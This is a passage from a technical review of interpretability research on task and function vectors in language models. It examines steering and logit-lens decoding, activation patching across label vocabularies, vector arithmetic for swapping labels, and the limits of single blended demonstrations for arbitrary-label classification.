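The most striking of the ten cases was naming capitals in the base Llama model. The vector reached 88% with its best template, but the right capital could be decoded from the hidden states for only 5.6% of countries. Those hidden states came from runs without the vector, so the result shows that a vector can bring out answers that weren't readable beforehand. It isn't direct evidence of which words the vector contains.

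Steering was also scored more leniently than decoding. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas decoding counted only the first token of the answer at the next position. When Nadaf decoded the base Llama model's hidden states after adding the vector, the capital was still readable at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token probabilities, so it should have shown any capital the model was about to output. Either the capitals usually came a few tokens later, or the lens output was checked for a different version of the token, such as one without a leading space. Part of the gap between 88% and 5.6% may therefore come from the scoring.

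The three opposite cases, where the answer was decodable but the vector failed, were all in Mistral and are weak evidence. Two involved rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. For that task, Nadaf only checked which of two sentiments the hidden state favored, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, far above the 10% cutoff. The third was spelling words backwards in the base model, where decoding accuracy was 13.8% and steering accuracy was 3.0%.

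It's also possible that the answers were present in a form that the logit lens can't read. Rescaling and shifting the hidden states at each layer closed only one of 14 gaps (Nadaf counts 14 cases in this analysis and 10 in the main one). A small neural network trained to find the answers did better, succeeding in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it put the right letter in its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens. The same network trained on scrambled answers reached only 34.6%, so most of the improvement came from real information about the word.

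The scrambled control matters even more when there are few possible answers. For the colours of objects, the network scored 82% to 88% in every model, but the scrambled version did at least as well, because there are only about eight colours and the test accepts any answer in the top ten. For the same reason, the top-ten test would be useless for a task with two class labels.

These findings limit what we can infer from the earlier decodings. The capitals in Todd's vector are real traces of the answers, but vectors can work without such traces, so the capitals may not be what makes this one work. And a sentiment vector could contain "positive" and "negative" even if decoding it didn't reveal them. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions to compute something, rather than as pushes towards particular answers. That is plausible for the tasks in the study, but none of them involves sorting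 inputs into named classes. The clearest evidence about class labels is still the sentiment vector in Todd's paper, which is full of label words.

### Could we swap the labels by arithmetic?

If a vector contains its old label words, it might be possible to subtract them and add new ones. Todd and colleagues tried something similar with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item. They then combined these into a vector for giving the capital of the last item:

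$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

This works exactly if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation, $v_{p,o} = a_p + b_o$. The parts for "first" and "copy" cancel, which leaves $a_{\text{last}} + b_{\text{capital}}$.

In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from demonstrations and 32% for ten demonstrations in the prompt. When the task was to translate the last item into French, the combined vector was right 6% of the time and the direct vector 16%. The combined vector did better in seven of the eight tasks, though by only one percentage point in one of them.

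If the vectors were exact sums, the combined vector would equal the direct one and score the same. GPT-J's rise from 15% with the direct vector to 60% with the combined one doesn't fit that formula. GPT-J was bad at the full task even with demonstrations, so its direct vector was probably poor, and the easier tasks produced better vectors to combine. On capitals, Llama 2 13B fell from 73% with the direct vector to 37% with the combined one. The formula fits Llama 2 70B best. Its two vectors scored within 8 points of each other on every task, although both did badly on French.

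Todd's arithmetic changed which item the model picks from a list. It never changed the answer words while keeping the task the same, but the same reasoning suggests how to try. We could extract one vector from film reviews whose "positive" and "negative" labels are random, and another from reviews with random "cat" and "dog" labels. Call these $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$. They should contain the label words and the format but not the link between reviews and labels. The swapped vector would be

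$$v^*_{\text{film, new}} = v_{\text{film, old}} - u_{\text{old}} + u_{\text{new}}.$$

Todd, Hendel and Nadaf did not test this proposal. One advantage is that the recipient prompt could be just a review, because $u_{\text{new}}$ would supply the new words. But random labels don't establish which word goes with which class, so at best the model would separate the two classes, possibly with the words swapped.

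A second task could supply the assignment. Suppose we have demonstrations about whether restaurant orders arrived on time, labelled "positive" and "negative" in one set and "cat" and "dog" in the other, with "cat" for on time. We would then compute

$$v^*_{\text{film, new}} = v_{\text{film, old}} - v_{\text{order, old}} + v_{\text{order, new}}.$$

The difficulty is that a vector may also contain a link between the classes of a task and its labels, which belongs to neither the task nor the labels alone. If we write this link as $g$, so that $v_{t,L} = a_t + b_L + g_{t,L}$ for task $t$ and labels $L$, the swapped vector differs from a vector extracted directly from film reviews with cat/dog labels by

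$$v^*_{\text{film, new}} - v_{\text{film, new}} = (g_{\text{film, old}} - g_{\text{film, new}}) - (g_{\text{order, old}} - g_{\text{order, new}}).$$

The difference is zero if changing the labels affects the link in the same way for both tasks. That is plausible for reviews and late orders, because "cat" stands for the good outcome in both, but much less plausible if the second task is sorting numbers into even and odd.

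To test the proposal, we would first check that the film vector and the direct cat/dog vector both work. We would also measure how well $v_{\text{order, new}}$ does on film reviews by itself, since a vector that links "cat" to good news might already sort them. Suppose the direct vector classifies 85% of reviews correctly and the order vector 60%. If the swapped vector also scored about 60%, or kept producing "positive" and "negative", that would refute the idea that labels can be exchanged by addition, at least for that model and those tasks. A score near 85% would support it.

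Even a clear failure wouldn't show that the model treats the task and its labels as one thing. The model could judge the review first and look up the label in the demonstrations at a later layer, so the vector would not contain the link between the judgment and the label.

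## Can an answer inferred under one set of labels be expressed in another?

If a model classifies a review before selecting the label word, the hidden states at some intermediate layer should encode the classification but not the word. Tao and colleagues looked for such a layer by moving hidden states from prompts with true/false labels into prompts with cat/dog labels. In a band of middle layers, the model usually output the first prompt's answer using the second prompt's labels. Each hidden state came from a single query, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about task vectors and function vectors.

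### The hypotheses and a single exchange

Tao and colleagues wanted to explain why irrelevant labels in the demonstrations sometimes barely reduce a model's accuracy. They proposed three hypotheses:

1. The model first infers the answer (the inference function) and then puts it into a label word (the verbalization function).
2. The inference function stays the same when the labels change, for example from true/false to cat/dog.
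3. The two functions occupy largely separate groups of consecutive layers, and these groups are the same for every label vocabulary.

The hypothesis about layers is a working assumption that makes the other two testable. It came from a preliminary study of Gemma-7B. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's answer from the last token's hidden state in prompts with true/false labels. They then applied the probes to prompts with other labels. Accuracy stayed high in layers 15 to 20 and fell to chance in the last eight layers. So a pattern that separates the two answers under true/false also separates them under other labels, but only up to about layer 20. The researchers then used interventions to test whether the model uses this pattern.

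Most of the interventions used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Someone is making music" follows from "A woman is playing the violin". Suppose the donor prompt has 16 demonstrations labelled "true" or "false" and ends with this pair, which the model would label "true". The recipient prompt has demonstrations labelled "cat" (it follows) or "dog" (it doesn't) and ends with a different pair, which the model would label "dog". The experimenters replace the recipient's hidden state at the last token in one layer with the donor's state from the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual and can still attend to the cat/dog demonstrations.

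If the model still answers "dog", the exchange had no effect. If it answers "true", it has copied the donor's word. The hypotheses predict "cat", the donor's answer in the recipient's vocabulary, which neither run would have produced alone. The two prompts have to end with different sentence pairs. Otherwise, the recipient could reach "cat" from its own query.

### How the experiment was scored

The flip rate at layer $\ell$ is the share of exchanges that produce the predicted word:

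$$F_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,T_\ell(x_i \leftarrow x'_i) = c_i\,\big].$$

Here $T_\ell(x_i \leftarrow x'_i)$ is the model's answer to recipient prompt $x_i$ after it receives the state from donor prompt $x'_i$, and $c_i$ is the predicted word. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The prediction is based on the model's answer in the donor run, even if that answer was wrong.

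Tao and colleagues chose the pairs so that the predicted word always differs from the recipient's original answer. An exchange that has no effect therefore scores 0%, and one that makes the model pick between "cat" and "dog" at random scores 50%. They count 70% as adequate evidence and 90% as very strong. The 70% threshold is fairly lenient, because the flip rate could reach it if the answer carried over in only 40% of cases and the model guessed between the two labels in the rest.

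As a baseline, they exchanged states between two prompts that both used the default labels. If the cat/dog curve stays close to this baseline at a given layer, they conclude that the model has processed both label vocabularies the same way up to that layer. If the curve diverges from it, the later processing probably depends on the labels.

The study covers four open models without instruction training: Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Three datasets contain sentence pairs (MultiNLI, RTE and ANLI), one contains film reviews (IMDb), and one contains news items on four topics (AG News). For the sentence pairs, the alternatives to true/false were entailment/not entailment, yes/no, good/bad, cat/dog, foo/bar and black/white. Each dataset supplied 300 test examples, except RTE, which has only 277. The reported rates are averages over three runs with different demonstrations.

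They concentrated on settings where the model's ordinary accuracy was above 0.7, since a model that can't do the task has no inferred answer to express in other labels. They excluded the two 7B models on ANLI for this reason, but they still report some settings below the cutoff. Choosing settings by accuracy rather than flip rate guards against selecting only the successes, but it limits the results to labels the model can handle. Prompt format also mattered a lot in the small models. When the word "Label:" preceded each answer, Gemma-7B's accuracy on RTE rose from 57% to 76% with cat/dog but fell from 78% to 63% with foo/bar. They therefore chose the prompt format separately for each model and dataset.

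### Where in the model the exchange works

In Gemma-7B on MultiNLI, exchanges in layers 1 to 17 had little effect, and the model mostly kept its original answer, "dog". In layers 18 to 20, nearly all the label vocabularies reached a flip rate of at least 70%, so "cat" was the usual output. From layer 21 on, the output gradually shifted from "cat" to the donor's own word, "true".

The other models went through the same stages at different depths. The table gives the approximate layers where flip rates peaked, with each model's ordinary accuracy under the new labels in brackets.

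| Model | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI), cat/dog | Film reviews (IMDb), cat/dog | News topics (AG News), a/b/c/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, 28 layers | 18–20 (70%) | 18–20 (71%) | 18–19 (81%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 32 layers | 15–19 (69%) | 17 only (78%) | 16–18 (75%) |
| Gemma-2-27B, 46 layers | 24–29 (91%) | 24–27 (88%) | 25 only (83%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 80 layers | 34–52 (95%) | 39–52 (91%) | 35–47 (86%) |

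Within a model, the first layer of the range barely changes between datasets, which supports the hypothesis that the same layers serve the same function each time. The last layer varies more. Someone who tested only layer 22 of Gemma-7B would conclude that an answer can't move between vocabularies.

The exchange was least stable on AG News, whose default labels are "world", "sports", "business" and "sci/tech". In the middle layers, many outputs changed early from the predicted label to the donor's own. Others were words that neither prompt had used as a label, such as "science", "technology" and "politics", the last for items that the default labels would put under "world". Tao and colleagues suggest that verbalization starts earlier with four classes and is easier to disturb. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the stray words do fit the donor's news items, so the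 judgement seems to have reached the recipient even when the output wasn't one of the new labels.

Studies of other tasks point to a similar order of steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) concludes that, on multiple-choice questions, models first choose an option and then link it to its symbol near the point where they answer. That task is easier in one respect, because the prompt states which symbol belongs to which option. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) moved last-token states from German-to-Italian translation prompts into French-to-Chinese prompts about other words, and concludes that models represent concepts independently of language. But a model learns the Chinese word for a concept in training, whereas it can learn that "cat" means "true" only from the demonstrations.

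### Does the recipient solve the problem again?

Tao and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. The donor's state might describe the donor's two sentences without containing an answer. The recipient's later layers could then use the cat/dog demonstrations to do the task from this description, and "cat" would be the model's normal response to a new query. In that case the exchange would have moved an input rather than an answer, and the result would not be evidence of a shared inference function.

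There is a plausible mechanism for this. Cho et al. (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, propose that a model merges each demonstration's text with its label, searches for demonstrations that resemble the query, and copies their labels. When they disabled these steps, in-context learning got much worse. A recipient given a description of the violin sentences could find the demonstrations most like them and copy "cat". However, this search compares texts by features that matter for the task. If the description already places the violin pair near other pairs where one sentence follows from the other, it is close to being an answer, and the two explanations are nearly the same.

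The published accuracies put a limit on how much re-solving could explain. On MultiNLI, Gemma-7B is right 88.9% of the time with true/false and 70.2% with cat/dog. Suppose the recipient solves the donor's sentence pair again with its usual cat/dog accuracy. If its errors were unrelated to the donor's, the two would agree in

$$0.889\times 0.702 + 0.111\times 0.298 \approx 66\%$$

of cases. If the recipient repeated every error that the donor made, they would agree in $1-(0.889-0.702)\approx 81\%$ of cases. A flip rate of 70% is therefore compatible with re-solving, while a rate well above 81% wouldn't be. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B gives a maximum of 99%, because its accuracy hardly depends on the labels, so flip rates can't settle the question there. It would be more informative to look only at cases where the donor answered wrongly and the recipient would have answered the same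 pair correctly. If the output followed the donor's error, an answer must have moved.

Tao and colleagues replied to the objection with a second experiment, in which the two runs did different tasks. Both prompts contained sentence pairs from MultiNLI and used the labels "true" and "false". The recipient's task was still to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The donor had one of four other tasks:

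- say whether the sentences came from government files or fiction
- say whether they came from government files or telephone recordings
- say whether the second sentence contained a negation
- say whether all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first

They had to add instructions to every example, because the models did poorly without them.

If the donor's sentences come from a government file, the donor answers "true". If neither sentence follows from the other, a recipient that received only a description of them would do its own task and answer "false". If it answers "true" instead, the state must also have carried some information about the donor's task. A recipient doing its own task should match the donor about half the time if the two tasks' answers are unrelated. In every setting except one in Mistral, the flip rate rose well above 50% before the effect in the cat/dog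 experiment had disappeared.

This reply is convincing for the tasks about the source of the sentences but weaker for negation and word overlap. Models are known to use both features as shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The labels match these shortcuts, since "true" stood for overlapping words in one task and for the absence of negation in the other. A recipient that re-solved its own task would therefore often give the same answer as the donor on these two tasks.

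In Llama-3.1-70B, flip rates for negation and overlap peaked from layer 34, the same layer as in the cat/dog experiment on MultiNLI, but flip rates for the two tasks about sources peaked only from layers 40 and 41. So in layers 34 to 39 of this model, re-solving could still account for part of the cat/dog result. Alternatively, Llama may need more layers to identify where a sentence came from. In the other three models, flip rates for all four tasks peaked from the same layer, which favours the view that an answer was already present.

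Another possibility, which the second experiment doesn't exclude, is that the donor's state could contain the donor's task along with its sentences, and the recipient's later layers could do that task. Hendel's experiments make this plausible, because a state from one prompt made the model abandon the task that the other prompt demonstrated. The probes are evidence against it for Gemma-7B, where the answer was already readable in the layers that mattered, but they covered only one model and one dataset.

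Tao and colleagues accept that this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with new labels, because it's hard to control what changes when the task changes, and the flip rates vary more. They also don't claim that the models judge whether one sentence really follows from another. The inference function could be any process that produces the answer, including one that relies on shortcuts.

### Is the answer stored as the word "true"?

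Even if an answer transferred between label sets, it might have transferred as a word. Whatever the labels are, the model could form something close to "true" in its middle layers and then use the demonstrations to translate it into "cat". The flip rates would look the same, but the middle layers would contain the default label rather than a judgement independent of any vocabulary.

The second experiment gives some support to this reading. Whether a sentence comes from a government file has nothing to do with truth, and only the donor's prompt connects "government" with "true". If the state contained just the judgement "government file", the recipient could not have turned it into "true", since its own prompt uses that word for something else. Yet the exchange worked to some degree, and in three of the four models it worked from the same middle layers as the cat/dog exchange. By those layers,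 the state seems to have contained either the donor's label or a general sense of "yes" that the donor had attached to government files. It could also have contained the donor's whole task, as in the possibility above, which would include the connection to "true".

The number of layers at which the exchange works suggests the same conclusion. In Mistral on film reviews, the exchange worked at layers 17 to 24 when the new labels were good/bad, but only at layer 17 when they were cat/dog. A state that already leans towards the word "positive" should be easier to turn into "good" than into "cat". But a state that contains an abstract judgement might produce the same pattern if the model can more easily map that judgement to labels that fit it.

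The stray words on AG News are evidence against the simplest version of this reading. If the middle layers contained the default label itself, a failed translation should produce "world" or the first part of "sci/tech". The model also produced "politics" and "science", so the state probably describes the topic in more detail than the label does. The middle layers may hold a meaning close to several ordinary words, including the default label. Models may also differ on this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that models adjust in different ways to unusual answer symbols in multiple-choice questions.

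All the published exchanges ran from default labels to new ones. Tao and colleagues state this in their method, and their appendices contain no exchange from cat/dog to true/false. We therefore know that later layers in a cat/dog prompt can use a state from a true/false prompt, but not whether a cat/dog prompt produces an equally usable state. The probe results suggest that it does in Gemma-7B, since the answer could be decoded from prompts with other labels, but nobody inserted those states into a true/false prompt to see whether the model would answer "true".

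Running the exchange in reverse would fill this gap, but it wouldn't show whether the state contains a word, because a cat/dog prompt could also pass through "true" internally. An exchange from foo/bar to cat/dog would have the same problem. Swapping the default labels in the donor demonstrations would be more informative here too. For the violin pair, the donor's word would then be "false", so the recipient should answer "dog" if the state contains that word and "cat" if it contains the judgement. This test would need a large model, since smaller ones tend to ignore swapped labels.

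### Moving an answer and moving a task

A task vector has to produce different answers to different queries. Suppose we took the state from the violin prompt at layer 18 of Gemma-7B and inserted it into 100 cat/dog prompts, each ending with a new sentence pair. If the hypotheses are right, the model should usually answer "cat" whether or not one sentence follows from the other, so the state would be useless as a task vector.

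The recipient also needed much less from the donor than it would in a task-vector test, because its own demonstrations (usually 16, all correctly labelled) already specified both the task and the labels.

Still, the state that Tao and colleagues moved is closely related to Hendel's task vector. Both are complete hidden states at the last token, but here the donor prompt has a real query and the recipient prompt has its own demonstrations. When Gemma-7B received a state from a true/false prompt in layers 1 to 17, it still answered the recipient's query, mostly with the correct vocabulary. Any information in that state about the words "true" and "false" didn't replace "cat" and "dog".

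That is mildly encouraging for transfer, because Hendel's vectors overrode the answers that the recipient's demonstrations implied. But both prompts had the same task, and the later layers could have retrieved the new labels from the demonstrations again, so we can't tell whether the inserted state contributed to the answer. We also don't know Hendel's best layer for Gemma-7B, which might lie outside this range.

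The depths of the effective layers are consistent with the model first identifying the task, then working out the answer, and then choosing the word. Todd's function vectors work best when added about a third of the way up the model, while on MultiNLI the answers in these experiments became movable between 43% and 64% of the way up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and inserted different kinds of activation.

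If the sequence is right, a task vector could work with new labels as long as it enters the model early and the prompt assigns the labels. The later layers would then express the inferred answer in the new words, much as they did for an answer from another prompt. It remains untested whether the vector can make the model do the task without also carrying over the old labels.

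## Do tasks with arbitrary labels produce a single task vector at all?

To test whether a vector works with new labels, we need one that works with its original labels. Models clearly form such vectors for tasks like naming capitals. It's less certain that they do when the labels are arbitrary. The model can then learn the label assignment only from the demonstrations, and it may need to combine several of them.

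A prompt for the capitals task might contain "Japan → Tokyo". The model learned this fact in training, so the demonstration only has to indicate which familiar relation to use. The demonstration "wkc → 0" fits many different rules. The 0 could stand for short strings, strings without vowels, or strings that start with "w", or it could be the answer to every query. Film reviews labelled "cat" or "dog" fall in between. The model can already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so once it identifies that the labels mark sentiment, one demonstration is enough to show which label is which. Until then, "cat" could also stand for comedies or long reviews.

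A model could handle a task with arbitrary labels by keeping the demonstrations separate and comparing each new query with all of them, roughly as Cho et al. propose. It would then not need the single query-independent vector that Hendel et al. described.

### Patching one token or many

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of task in LLaMA-7B in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, later revised as *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In their main labelling task, the input is a string of one to ten random letters, and the answer is 0 for up to five letters and 1 for six or more. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy on this task. On the capitals task, one demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further ones added little.

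They then tried two patches. The first copies the usual task vector, which is the hidden state at the last token (the final arrow), into a run that has no useful demonstrations. They tested this vector both from a single prompt and averaged over several. The second patch copies the hidden state at the answer token of every demonstration into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random answers, which give the model no information about the rule.

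Both patches worked for capitals. For labelling tasks, the accuracies were as follows, where guessing would score about 0.50.

| Labelling rule | Real demonstrations | Last token, averaged | Last token, one prompt | Every answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length, letters a and b only | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| String length, all letters in both cases | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
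| Digit is 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The same, 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

On strings of a and b, real demonstrations beat guessing by 28 points. The averaged task vector recovered 11 of those points (39%), and the answer-token patches recovered 16 (57%). On the digit task, the averaged vector did slightly better than the answer-token patches, although the paper's text claims an advantage for the patches in every task. The gap was 0.02, which could be chance, and real demonstrations scored only 0.64 on this task, which leaves little room to compare methods.

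Zheng and colleagues conclude that these tasks have no task vector. Their numbers fit a weak one better. The averaged vector beat the single-prompt vector in every row, so the prompts probably share a small common component that averaging makes clearer. (The average also draws on more demonstrations than any one prompt contains.)

The comparison between the two patches also isn't quite fair, because the answer-token patch moves one vector per demonstration and its recipient prompt still shows the model the format and the labels 0 and 1. Together these give the model nearly the same information as the demonstrations, so the patch's success doesn't show that the model forms a compact representation of the rule.

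Other results also suggest that the information stays spread out. When Zheng and colleagues reset the answer tokens in a normal run one after another, accuracy on string length fell gradually. For capitals, patching the answer tokens worked best in earlier layers than patching the last token, as if the model first stored information at each answer and then gathered it into one vector. They did not see this pattern for string length. The problem may extend beyond labelling, since Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina report in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that the complex tasks in a set of 3,096 rely on more than one vector.

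In these tasks, LLaMA-7B had to discover the relevant property and the boundary between the classes. This is harder than learning new names for familiar classes, as with film reviews labelled cat or dog. But the labels weren't fully arbitrary, because 1 always went with the longer string or the larger number, and this made the tasks easier. Reversing the labels would have shown by how much.

### What "abstract" means for the answer tokens

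If the answer-token states contain the rule, it matters for transfer whether they encode it independently of particular strings and labels. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the encoding is independent of the strings. At each layer, they identified the directions along which the answer-token states differ between short and long strings. They then removed only those directions and let the model answer the query.

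After the removal, accuracy was poor in early layers but little changed around layer 13, where patching the answer tokens helps most. They conclude that the states there contain a high-level abstraction of the rule, and no longer just the length of one string and its answer.

States that are "abstract" in this sense can still depend on the labels. The procedure removed string length and deliberately kept everything else, including the answer. From the early layers to the late ones, states for 0 were clearly separate from states for 1, whereas separation by length peaked at layer 2 and then declined. So the middle-layer states had lost much of the information about the input but kept the label. If moved into a prompt with cat/dog labels, they would probably still carry the 0 and 1 labels.

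The removal test also removes only what a linear method can find. A feature such as "a long string labelled 1" could survive in a form the method misses, and then the states would contain less of a general rule than the result suggests.

### Why one blended demonstration might not be enough

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector acts as a single blended demonstration. This may explain weak task vectors, since a blended demonstration can supply only as much as one demonstration could. In their simplified transformer, the conjecture allows rank-one rules, which have the form $W = ab^\top$ for two fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. A short proof shows why these rules fail on two-way tasks.

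A rank-one rule turns any input $z$ into a multiple of $a$, because $Wz = a\,(b\cdot z)$. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $a$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying the rule again gives

$$y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y,$$

so $c$ is 1 or −1. The two items are either identical or exact opposites.

Dong and colleagues checked this in real models by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses, such as turning verbs into "-ing" forms and "-ing" forms back into verbs. The table compares results from task vectors extracted from ten demonstrations with results from four real demonstrations in the prompt.

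| Kind of task | Llama-13B, vector | Llama-13B, four demonstrations | Pythia-12B, vector | Pythia-12B, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8% | 84.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |
| Lists and letters | 86.2% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Translation | 73.5% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 72.4% |
| Word forms | 85.2% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 88.9% |
| Two-way tasks | 50.7% | 67.2% | 42.3% | 57.9% |

The vectors did worst on the two-way tasks, with 42.3% in Pythia against 62–85% elsewhere. But those tasks were also the hardest with real demonstrations. Llama's vector scored 16.5 points below four demonstrations on two-way tasks, and 16.0 points below on knowledge tasks, where the theory predicts no special limit. The averages are therefore weak evidence for a limit specific to two-way tasks.

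Individual tasks are better evidence, especially those the model does well with demonstrations. In Llama-7B, the vector scored at least 0.95 when the task was only to add "-ing" to verbs or only to remove it. When one task combined both directions, the vector scored 0.41, against 0.80 with ten real demonstrations. On the combined task for singulars and plurals, the vector scored 0.51, against 0.76 with demonstrations. Copying a letter and giving antonyms were exceptions, with vectors scoring 0.98 and 0.73, close to real demonstrations. Dong and colleagues expected this, because a copy is identical to the original and they treat an antonym as the original's opposite.

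A simpler explanation for the exceptions is that "give the antonym" is one familiar relation that works in both directions, so the model doesn't have to select between two relations. Changing the case of a letter does require that selection, and with the vector the model could produce the right letter, but its case was almost random.

Taken literally, the rank-one limit also predicts that a task vector can't map both France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, because every answer would have to be a multiple of the same vector. Real task vectors do this well, so real models must be using the vector to select a relation they learned in training, which the simplified transformer can't do. Training doesn't teach a model that "cat" stands for a favourable review, so with arbitrary labels there is no stored relation to select, and the limits of a single blended demonstration may apply in full.

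### What blending does to the label assignment

Two demonstrations are enough to see the problem. Write $x = 1$ for a favourable review and $x = -1$ for an unfavourable one, and $y = 1$ for "cat" and $y = -1$ for "dog". The prompt labels a favourable review "cat" and an unfavourable one "dog". With blending weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, a model that keeps the demonstrations apart can learn the rule

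$$W_{\text{separate}} = \beta_1x_1y_1 + \beta_2x_2y_2 = \beta_1 + \beta_2.$$

A positive result sends favourable reviews to "cat". A task vector of the kind that Dong and colleagues describe blends the inputs and the answers first, and only then multiplies them:

$$W_{\text{blended}} = (\beta_1y_1 + \beta_2y_2)(\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2.$$

If both weights are 0.5, the first rule has strength 1 and the second has strength 0. Swapping the labels, so that the favourable review is "dog", changes the first rule's strength to −1, as it should, but leaves the blended vector unchanged, so the blended vector carries no information about the label assignment.

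With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the blended rule keeps the right sign, but its strength is only 0.04. Real reviews also have features such as length and topic, which don't cancel in the blend and could easily outweigh such a small effect. The blend would best preserve what the demonstrations have in common, which is that the inputs are film reviews and the answers are "cat" or "dog". Todd's sentiment vector looks much like this, since it contained both label words but had little effect.

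The failure in this example comes from how the simplified transformer weights demonstrations, not from the rank limit. A rank-one rule can separate two classes if the blend gives cat demonstrations positive weights and dog demonstrations negative ones, but the transformer's weights depend on a demonstration's position in the prompt rather than its label.

Dong and colleagues word the conjecture more loosely in the version they published at ICLR in 2026. They describe the vector as a representative demonstration "distilled from the original ones" and drop the linear combination from the conjecture's name. A distilled demonstration could preserve the assignment in a way that a weighted average can't. But it would still be a single demonstration, and LLaMA-7B needed about eight to learn the rule for string length.

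If one vector acts like one demonstration, adding more vectors should help. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing the state at every arrow in the prompt instead of only the last. On Llama-13B's two-way tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. They attribute the small gain to the model's reliance on the last arrow, the only one that can attend to the whole prompt.

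### How demonstrations add up in a real model

The weighted sum that Wang and colleagues found for function vectors shows how far real models fit this picture. To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and extracted a vector $v_i$. They then fitted the weights:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

A single set of weights, shared across a whole batch of prompts, accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average. When inserted into prompts with only a query, the reconstructed vectors had most of the effect of the originals.

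This doesn't fully confirm the blending account, because adding up demonstrations doesn't by itself destroy the assignment of labels, provided that the model has already linked each label to the right property of its review. Each $v_i$ comes from heads that read a complete demonstration, so it could contain the pairing "favourable, so cat" as a separate feature, in addition to the review and the label. We can write this as $v_i = r(x_i) + s(y_i) + g(x_i, y_i)$, where $r$ represents the review, $s$ the label and $g$ the pairing. With two equally weighted demonstrations, swapping the labels leaves the total of the $r$ and $s$ terms unchanged, so the sums for the two assignments can differ only in their $g$ terms.

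Making that link is difficult when every demonstration is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem, using prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one rule and the rest fit only one. The function-vector heads paid more attention to the unambiguous demonstrations. The difference grew when information could pass between demonstrations, and in these prompts that exchange improved the vector mainly by directing attention.

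With arbitrary labels, the model may have no unambiguous demonstration to attend to. For example, "A moving, funny film → cat" could mean that "cat" labels positive reviews or that it labels comedies. The model would have to compare demonstrations to rule out the alternatives, and the result of that comparison might not be captured in a single vector. An experimenter could test this by extracting function vectors from cat/dog prompts before and after reversing the labels, then checking whether the change in the vectors reverses the model's answers.

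### Vectors designed for classification

Some newer methods get much better results on classification. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* starts from the idea that a good vector should reproduce the probabilities the model would give with demonstrations in the prompt. It finds that smaller gaps between the two sets of probabilities go with higher accuracy. Across four earlier methods, four datasets and two models, most of the correlations are above 0.6 in magnitude.

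The paper then designs a vector to close this gap. It runs the model on many unlabelled queries, with and without demonstrations, and records the last token's final hidden state as $h_{\text{icl}}$ and $h_{\text{zs}}$. A regression finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts the difference:

$$W h_{\text{zs}}(x) \approx h_{\text{icl}}(x) - h_{\text{zs}}(x).$$

For a new query, the method computes $v = W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ and adds it to the state. The method improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task vectors across eight classification datasets and five models. Vectors from a larger model also improved a smaller model's accuracy by 6.4%.

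This method avoids the difficulty because it uses a different vector $v$ for every query instead of a single task vector. The matrix $W$ stays fixed, and it can store much more than one vector can, including which kind of review goes with which label. If the demonstrations used "cat" and "dog" and the model followed them, $W$ could learn that assignment from the changes in the final states.

It would also be unlikely to transfer to new labels, because the addition happens after the last layer, when the only remaining step is to convert the state into word probabilities. No later layer could look up "cat" in the prompt and use it in place of "positive". The evaluation also compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model can pass even if it gives some other word a higher probability.

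Another approach is to train the vector directly instead of extracting it. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when trained vectors are inserted in early layers, the model rotates them towards directions that make the relevant labels more probable. If the training answers follow a particular label assignment, the trained vector can encode it. This would show that the model can use such a vector, but not that it forms one while reading demonstrations. Because training rewards the labels used in training, it also does not push the vector to encode the task separately from them.

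### What a failed transfer would mean

The averaged vector for string length scores 61% with its own two labels. If half of its advantage over guessing carried over to new labels, it would score 55.5%. With 200 queries, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so we couldn't distinguish that score from guessing. If a vector scores 50% with its own labels, it has no advantage to carry over, so we would learn nothing about the new vocabulary by testing it.

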